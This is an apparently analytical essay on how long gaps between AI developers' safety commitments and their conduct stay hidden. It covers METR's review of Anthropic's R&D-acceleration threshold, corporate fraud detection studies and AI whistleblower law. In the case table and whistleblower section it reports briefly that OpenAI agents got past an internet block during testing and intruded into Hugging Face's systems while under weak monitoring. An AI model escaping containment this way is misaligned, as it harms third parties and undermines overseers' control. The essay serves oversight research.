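Anthropic's scaling policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, progress may outrun safety work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that two conditions must hold for the threshold to be met. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other resources. Anthropic treats meeting the threshold as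 a possible early warning of the danger, not as proof of it.

Anthropic revised this threshold shortly before it had to report on it. The version Cotra describes took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, lists the update among the changes to the policy. The report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. One of them, known only as Model 2, was more powerful than anything the company sold, and Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

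Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

METR could also read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two wordings side by side. The table adds METR's own figures.

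| Source | Period | Wording or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | July 2026 | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | July 2026 | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low; yet "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | July 2026 | 1.97 |
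| METR's estimate from its own investigation | October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the evidence could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2. Anthropic acknowledged this in the private version, but in the public one it said "not yet" and that it had become less confident in general. The public wording is defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Merck's press release on Vioxx had a similar fault, because it gave only one explanation. Anthropic's omission was milder, because it did tell readers that it had become less sure.

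### What METR found with inside access

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These criticisms concerned the quality of the argument, and METR needed data to judge whether the conclusion was wrong.

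METR got the data between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal records on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4.

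METR then drew on evidence it could not publish to make a broader judgment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

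An outsider with only public data could hardly have reached this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on released models also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. The dates when Anthropic's staff gained access to those models also matter, because staff can use an unreleased model to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

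METR published its two reports on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It therefore disagreed with Anthropic about whether a warning was due in August.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, went further and concluded from the published reports that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable but depends on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained past rate, whereas METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. With a faster baseline, the ratio would fall below 2 unless METR's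 central estimate was also too low.

### The redactions

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of the bottlenecks that might slow its research, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

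Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder who had answered the complaints about its non-disparagement terms, also replied to METR. He said that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

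This reason deserves some weight, because spreading such methods could speed up the process the threshold is meant to warn about. But the deletions also protect Anthropic from scrutiny, and readers can't judge whether each one was necessary. METR noted, however, that much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic also did not use its redaction rights to suppress METR's disagreement or the private sentence that was less reassuring than its public one.

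The company also dropped METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders had needed this kind of figure to test OpenAI's 20% pledge, and they still do not have it for Anthropic.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

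More access led to more secrecy, as a smaller review from October shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen much less information that a competitor would want.

### Anthropic's statement of November 10

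Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. In the week METR published its reports, investors could read in the company's amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company gave as its reasons its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not observations of its current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

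One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that this statement and the one in the prospectus can both be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording supports him, because under it expected progress counts as well as observed progress.

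The November statement therefore does not prove METR right about July. Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold by November, but its reasons do not contradict its August judgment of the older models. It is also unclear whether METR's reports caused the change. Anthropic was already moving toward it in the first amendment, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors early.

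Anthropic had also planned to finish certain work before reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz lists four such plans from the August report, including ambitious research on security and an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic would log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. He thought the company was not close to completing all four. Under the scaling policy these are goals rather than firm commitments, so missing them would depart from a published plan without breaking a promise. An evaluator could check for such a departure far more easily than for a factor of two.

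*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's pace with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On September 12, while METR was working inside the company, Amodei used the essay to urge the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Amodei had addressed the whole industry, and Anthropic had said since February that it would not promise to pause alone, so it did not break a commitment. But people who took his essay to mean that Anthropic itself was slowing down were mistaken.

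The August wording is best described as a disputed judgment about uncertain evidence, combined with an incomplete account of the company's own doubts. Only the omission is a gap in the sense used for the other cases, and it is small.

### Dating the discoveries

Like the bank examiners at Wells Fargo, METR was no longer an outsider on this subject once it was working inside Anthropic. The first outside signal is therefore the publication of its reports on November 5. METR's investigation took eleven of the twelve weeks between Anthropic's report and that date. Comparing the public and private wordings would have taken a day, so a reviewer free to publish that comparison alone could have cut most of the delay.

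The entry for OpenAI's earlier warnings uses August 26 as the latest possible date for the first outside signal, because OpenAI may have mentioned some of the warnings before then in updates on its blog and at a security conference.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Earlier warnings at OpenAI | Anthropic's threshold (disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | July 8–11, 2026: agents reach the internet, then enter Hugging Face's systems | May 26, 2026: agents first get past the internet block | August 14, 2026: the public report omits the company's view that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 |
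| Insider knowledge | July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | About May 26, within one team | By August 14: the private version |
| First outside signal | July 16: Hugging Face discloses an attack | August 26 at the latest: OpenAI's technical report | November 5: METR's reports |
| Public recognition | July 21: OpenAI's announcement | No separate date known | Within days of November 5: press coverage and McCandlish's reply |
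| Confirmation | July 21: OpenAI's announcement | August 26: the technical report | None for July; on November 10 Anthropic says it has met the threshold |
| Detection lag | 5 to 8 days | Up to 3 months | About 12 weeks |
| Recognition lag | 5 days | Unknown | A few days |
| Channel | The victim's disclosure, then the company's own investigation | The company's own report | An evaluator with inside access |

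## How long the lags are, and which signals ended them

METR published its findings about Anthropic within 12 weeks of the company's August report, while the first public trace of Wells Fargo's fake accounts took about eight years to appear. The table groups these two cases and 20 others by where the evidence was when the gap began. It leaves out Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements because the company has not said when it started using them.

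| Case | Onset | First outside signal | Public recognition | Detection lag | Recognition lag | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret conduct* | | | | | | |
| Vioxx: scientists' private view | March 2000 | November 2004 | November 2004 | 55 months | Under 2 weeks | Journalists with internal emails |
| Study 329 | July 2001 | June 2003 | June 2004 | 23 months | 12 months | Regulators, then a lawsuit |
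| Wells Fargo | 2002 | 2010 | May 2015 | About 8 years | About 5 years | Fired employees, a journalist, a city's lawsuit |
| Wirecard | 2015 | April 2015 | January 2019 | Near zero | 45 months | Journalists and short sellers, then a whistleblower |
| Dragonfly | Spring 2017 | August 2018 | August 2018 | 16 months | Under a month | Leaked documents |
| Project Maven | Late 2017 | March 2018 | March 2018 | 2–8 months | Almost none | Employees, then a journalist |
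| OpenAI's exit agreements | 2019 | May 2024 | May 2024 | About 5 years | A day | An employee who refused to sign |
| Project Mercury (alleged) | About 2020 | November 2025 | November 2025 | About 5 years | A few days | Documents from a lawsuit |
| Instagram research | March 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 | 6 months | Almost none | An employee's copies |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Late 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 or April 2026 | 5–10 months | A few days or 23 months | A departing team leader |
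| OpenAI's earlier warnings | May 2026 | August 2026 at the latest | No date known | Up to 3 months | Unknown | The company's own report |
| *Unread public records* | | | | | | |
| Vioxx: one-sided promotion | March 2000 | March 2000 | September 2001 | None | 18 months | A regulator |
| OpenAI's for-profit structure (disputed) | 2019 | 2019 | February 2024 at the latest | None | 4–5 years | A founder's lawsuit |
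| xAI's legal status | May 2024 | May 2024 | 2025, after May 5 | Near zero | A year or more | Journalists |
| OpenAI's removal of "safely" | January 2024 to late 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Weeks to 22 months | 3 months | An academic and a blogger |
| *Checkable published promises* | | | | | | |
| Google's weapons pledge | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | A few days at most | Almost none | Journalists comparing texts |
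| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 | None | 5 weeks | A watchdog |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed) | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | None | 5 days | A watchdog |
| Deep Think (disputed) | February 2026 | February 2026 | No date known | None | Unknown | A watchdog |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | None | Almost none | The company's announcement |
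| *Access by an evaluator* | | | | | | |
| Anthropic's threshold (disputed) | August 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | 12 weeks | A few days | An evaluator inside the company |
| *An incident rather than a gap* | | | | | | |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 5–8 days | 5 days | The victim |

### Medians for each group

The median is the middle value when the lags are sorted by length. The calculation uses the midpoint of the range for each uncertain lag and excludes the intrusion.

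| Where the evidence was | Cases | Median detection lag (range) | Median recognition lag (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the organization | 11 | 16 months (near zero to 8 years) | Under 2 weeks (almost none to 5 years; 10 cases) |
| In public records that few people read | 4 | None (none to 22 months) | 15–18 months (3 months to 5 years) |
| In a published promise and published conduct | 5 | None (a few days at most) | A few days (almost none to 5 weeks; 4 cases) |
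| In files open to an evaluator | 1 | 12 weeks | A few days |

These groups are so small that one case can move a median a long way. If the 2015 articles about Wirecard don't count as its first signal, the median detection lag for secret conduct rises from 16 months to 23. The sum of the two lags, from onset to public recognition, avoids this problem. Its median for secret cases is 35 months, and choosing the other date in any of the arguable cases doesn't change that.

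The figure for evaluators is based only on METR's work at Anthropic, so it isn't really a median. It also comes from a company that had invited the evaluator in.

Outsiders usually recognized secret conduct quickly once they had documents. The Vioxx emails, Dragonfly, the Instagram research, Project Mercury and OpenAI's exit agreements all came to light through internal documents, and in each case the news was widespread within a month. Accusations without documents took longer to spread. The 2010 lawsuit against Wells Fargo and the first articles about Wirecard each came about four or five years before wide coverage. Newspapers also pick the documents most likely to attract attention, which may explain part of the difference.

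Current or former employees supplied the first signal in at least five of the 11 secret cases, and probably in Dragonfly too. No auditor supplied the first signal in any of the 11.

### Who reveals fraud at large companies

Larger samples of corporate fraud show a different pattern in who speaks up first. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets and dropped those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such suits settle without an admission.

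For each case, the three economists read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events. The source was often not the one the public remembers. At the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the whistleblower. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table divides the other 152, first counting every case equally and then giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

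| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and academics | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
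| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The share for short sellers is partly a guess. Few of them announce themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had been unusually heavy in the months before the news. The share for employees may be too low, because some journalists presumably got secret tips from employees.

Employees matter more in the 11 secret cases, perhaps because the conduct was less visible in company accounts. Analysts and short sellers, who study accounts for a living, can find traces of invented revenue there, but OpenAI's exit agreements left no such trace.

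The economists also estimated how money and access affected who revealed each fraud, comparing the ten kinds of people in the table. Those who stood to gain money were 23 percentage points more likely to reveal it, while those without direct access to inside information were 15 points less likely. The effect of access weakened when larger cases got more weight, which suggests that outsiders will dig for information when the stakes are high enough.

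The best evidence on whether money encourages employees to expose fraud comes from health care. Under a federal law, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care (seven of only 17 cases) and 14% in other industries. The rewards don't appear to have attracted more baseless accusations, since the economists classed a smaller share of suits as frivolous in health care (37%) than in other industries (58%). OpenAI's exit agreements instead gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent.

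Who reveals fraud can change quickly. Auditors revealed 6% of the cases that outsiders or employees brought to light before Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounting in July 2002, and 24% afterward. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the same law gave them new protection against dismissal. Several reforms and scandals came at about the same time, and only 38 of the cases ended after the law passed, so these data aren't enough to tell which change mattered.

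### How long frauds last in larger samples

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, nearly three times as many as internal audits, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

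ACFE's 12-month figure and the 35-month figure for secret conduct measure different things. Most of ACFE's cases are frauds against an employer, such as a clerk who pays invoices from a company that doesn't exist. The employer is the victim and wants to catch the thief. ACFE also measures the lag only until the employer finds out, which may be long before the public does, if the public ever does. By that measure, Wells Fargo's lag would be close to zero, because the bank's own investigators knew in 2002.

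Some of ACFE's subgroups more closely resemble a gap between mission and conduct. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. The median was 24 months when an organization had falsified its financial statements.

The duration of frauds also varied with how they were discovered. Frauds that surveillance or monitoring caught had lasted six months, and those that police reported to the organization had lasted 24. Organizations with a formal channel for reporting fraud found it after 11 months, and those without one after 17. ACFE presents these as associations, and an organization that sets up such a channel probably does other things to catch fraud.

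Frauds against investors last somewhat longer. *Information Production and the Duration of Accounting Fraud* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2015) examined 300 frauds that led to SEC action. The median fraud affected six consecutive quarterly reports, or 18 months of accounts, and the longest affected 31 reports. Frauds were more likely to end just after a company issued its audited annual accounts, mainly in years when the auditor added an explanatory comment to an otherwise clean report. Such comments are usually routine, but they seem to have given some warning.

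Cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices, last longer still. Harrington and Wei (2017) report in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration ...* that in most studies, discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average. A cartel is like secret conduct at an AI company in that everyone who knows about it has a reason to keep quiet.

### The frauds nobody found

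None of these samples contains a fraud that stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many there are with the help of a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

The left side is the share of companies committing fraud, which nobody can observe. The numerator is the share that commit fraud and get caught, which is observable. The denominator is the chance that a fraud gets caught, and measuring this directly would require a list of all the frauds.

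The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen nearly provided such a list. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems they might inherit. Journalists and short sellers also searched the same companies for another Enron.

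The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003, so no company could have changed its behavior in anticipation. For each group, the share caught is the chance of committing fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. Dividing one group's share by the other's gives:

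(share caught at other companies) / (share caught at Andersen clients) = [Pr(fraud at others) × Pr(caught given fraud at others)] / [Pr(fraud at Andersen clients) × Pr(caught given fraud at Andersen clients)]

Two assumptions simplify the right side. If both groups committed fraud equally often, the two chances of fraud cancel. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, the chance of a fraud being caught there is 1. That leaves only the chance of a fraud being caught at an ordinary company. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at three of every 100 Andersen clients and one of every 100 other companies. Under these assumptions, three of every 100 other companies would also have committed fraud, so two of every three frauds there would have stayed hidden.

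The actual ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases the SEC pursued. The best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the first two categories, which new auditors were most likely to find. Lawsuits had exposed securities fraud at 3.4% of large companies in an average year. Dividing that by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing it.

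The second assumption is surely too strong, since even a determined new auditor misses some fraud. This makes the estimate an upper limit on detection and a lower limit on hidden fraud. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's clients, for example, the true chance of being caught elsewhere was 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Enron also made investigators more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, which further inflates the estimated detection rate.

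The first assumption would fail if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This is also evidence against the idea that the scandal merely brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, because that would have left fewer to make at the former Andersen clients.

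The one-third figure is a rough guide at best for AI developers. It comes from listed companies with audited accounts two decades ago, and some of the counts behind it are small (auditors detected only 21 of the frauds). Measuring the same thing for AI would require an event that suddenly exposed some developers to scrutiny but not others. Something a little like that happened when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own records.

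### Why young companies seem to be caught quickly

Hidden gaps also distort the lags of the gaps that do come out. Suppose that hidden gaps come to light at a constant rate of 15% a year. The average lag is then 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. A researcher who looks today at gaps that began five years ago will find only those that took less than five years to surface. At a rate r, the share known after T years is 1 − e^(−rT), and the average lag among the known ones is 1/r − T/(e^(rT) − 1). With r at 0.15, this gives:

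| Years since the gaps began | Share now known | Average lag of the known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 36% | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 53% | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 78% | 3.8 years |
| 20 | 95% | 5.6 years |

After five years, outsiders know about 53% of the gaps, and these took an average of 2.2 years to detect, a third of the true average. Statisticians call this *truncation*. The average can rise from one row to the next even if the company's honesty and its critics' skill stay the same.

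The 15% rate comes from research on cartels, where many researchers treat it as the yearly chance that the authorities catch one. Harrington and Wei point out that it measures the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including a quarrel among its members. If some cartels collapse by themselves, the yearly chance of being caught must be lower than 15%. If fewer than 15% of the remaining hidden gaps came to light each year, the true average lag would be longer than 6.7 years.

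Every gap in the comparison table for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began in the second half of 2023 or later, except OpenAI's exit agreements and for-profit structure. By December 2026, their lags could be no longer than about three and a half years, leaving aside those two exceptions. If an AI company had begun hiding something in July 2023 and it took as long to emerge as the Vioxx emails, outsiders would learn of it in February 2028, or in 2031 if it took as long as the gap at Wells Fargo.

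If a researcher applied the same cutoff to the 11 secret cases and stopped looking three and a half years after each gap began, the Vioxx emails, Wells Fargo, Project Mercury and OpenAI's exit agreements would all be missing. The median detection lag would be six months for the remaining seven cases, instead of 16 months for all 11.

A company's gaps start at different times. Suppose Anthropic, which is about five years old, had started new gaps at a steady pace since its founding, and outsiders had detected 15% of the remaining undetected gaps each year. Outsiders would now know of 30% of the gaps, and the average lag for those would be 1.5 years. Under the same assumptions, the figures for OpenAI, at 11 years old, would be 51% and 2.8 years. These figures don't estimate how many gaps either company has. They show that we should expect a young company to have a record of short lags even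 if detection is slow.

With so few cases, an estimate of the true average lag based on the known lags is close to useless. For gaps that began five years ago, an average known lag of 2.0 years would imply a true average of about four years, 2.2 would imply about seven, and 2.4 about 21. Changing the dates of one or two cases by a few months could produce any of these answers.

The constant rate is also a simplification. Black and colleagues found that accounting frauds became more likely to end the longer they had lasted, perhaps because each false report has to fit all the earlier ones. They excluded frauds that began after 2006 because some might not have been caught yet. A mission gap needn't become harder to keep up over time, since OpenAI, for example, could have used the same exit agreement unchanged for another ten years.

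Some gaps are also harder to find than others. Outsiders find the easy ones first, so gaps still hidden after several years tend to be the difficult ones, and a correction that assumes a single detection rate will understate how long those last. The published promises were all broken or withdrawn recently, in 2025 or 2026, and their median lag of a few days covers only the cases that watchdogs noticed. Harder cases, such as a contradiction on page 90 of a system card, may still be undetected.

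### Why famous cases make lags look long

The older cases have the opposite bias. Wells Fargo, Wirecard and Vioxx are well known partly because they went on for so long. Damage builds up over time. In ACFE's sample, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. Journalists and historians prefer large cases, which is also why the media's share in the 2010 fraud study nearly doubles when cases are weighted by size. A bank that stopped a scheme like Wells Fargo's after three months would probably not appear in any comparison of famous scandals.

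The effect can be large. If gaps were exposed at a constant rate of 15% a year, and a gap's chance of becoming famous were proportional to its length, the famous gaps would last 13.3 years on average, twice the average for all gaps.

Harrington and Wei showed that discovered cartels are a fair sample of how long cartels last if every cartel faces the same risks of collapse and discovery, and researchers can watch for long enough. When those risks differ between cartels, the average lifespan of discovered cartels can be too high or too low, though the error was modest in Harrington and Wei's data. Some researchers had expected discovered cartels to be shorter-lived than the rest, because discovery had cut them short. Others had expected them to be longer-lived, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention.

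That result is somewhat reassuring about old industries but says little about AI, because nobody has been able to observe AI companies for long. The lags in the table are probably too long for the older companies, because the selection favors famous cases, and almost certainly too short for the AI developers, because of truncation. The data therefore can't support the conclusion that outsiders catch AI companies much faster than they caught drug companies and banks, although a direct comparison of the two groups would suggest it.

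These cases can support a narrower claim. Within the same companies and the same few years, gaps that outsiders could check against a published text came out in days or weeks, while gaps that depended on internal evidence took months or years. For example, OpenAI's exit agreements stayed secret for five years, while its critics took five days to challenge the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Truncation cannot explain that difference, although the choice of cases might explain part of it.

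Better monitoring could also make the recorded lags longer for a while. Harrington and Chang (2009) found in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that when authorities get better at catching cartels, the weakest ones break up at once. The cartels discovered next therefore come from a longer-lasting group, and their average age rises before it falls. If new rules began to expose old gaps at AI developers, the first results might include lags of six or eight years, which readers could easily mistake for a sign that detection had become worse.

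## Whether insiders can speak: whistleblower law and company rules

In 10 of the 11 cases of secret conduct, people inside the organization knew of the gap when it began or soon afterward. In the other case, Wirecard, the first documented internal warning came about three years later. So for most of the detection lag, an insider could have told outsiders but didn't.

Something similar seems to have happened before the Hugging Face intrusion. On October 29, 2026, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had warned executives, months before the intrusion, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter cites the New York Times for this, and that OpenAI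 did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on August 31.

### Why the law often doesn't help

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can often break a safety promise without breaking the law. No known statute required OpenAI to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, so an employee who reported the shortfall to a regulator might have had no protection.

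The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even when no law is broken, but it protects only government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face intrusion as an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the intrusion and told a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing that person. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York goes further.

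California partly solved the problem by making it illegal to break some promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported violations of the law, so it now protects those who report breaches of the framework. SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers even when no law has been broken.

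| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including a breach of the company's own framework | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a responsible colleague |
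| Contractors and outside evaluators | No protection | |

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few causes, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that employees can't easily estimate the harm from a new kind of risk, and that the wording seems to exclude a danger to 49 people. The law is also unclear about which employees are responsible for critical safety incidents, which might mean everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the state could make up for some of these weaknesses by interpreting the law generously.

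The law is stronger on retaliation. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. A court can also block a dismissal while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue. The bigger deterrent is that the employee can sue for damages.

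An employee also has to check which document contains a promise. Anthropic put its detailed promises in its scaling policy and wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. Someone who reported a breach of the scaling policy might not be reporting a violation of SB 53, unless the company had also made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. Early drafts had broader protections, which legislators narrowed before the governor signed the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

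### Europe and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act, it protects people who go public. The EU's AI Act has its own provisions for whistleblowers, and in late 2025 the EU launched a tool for reporting concerns about AI companies securely, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A researcher in San Francisco could presumably send in a tip, but European law would be unlikely to stop an American employer from firing them. Like most American whistleblower laws, the directive covers a broken promise only if it breaches a legal rule.

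The proposed federal law would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains. Companies could not use employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

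The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their version would also cover contractors. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December, Congress is not known to have enacted the protections in any form.

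A narrower bill, which three members of the House introduced on October 9, 2026, might also help. It would protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so the bill could cover an employee who reported that a company had misled customers about its safety testing.

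### What companies publish about their own channels

SB 53 requires large developers to let employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. LawAI warns that a company could often guess who made a report, since few people may be entitled to use the channel, and that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify them.

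OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That October, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the policy vague about protections and noted that complaints went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in late 2025. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same.

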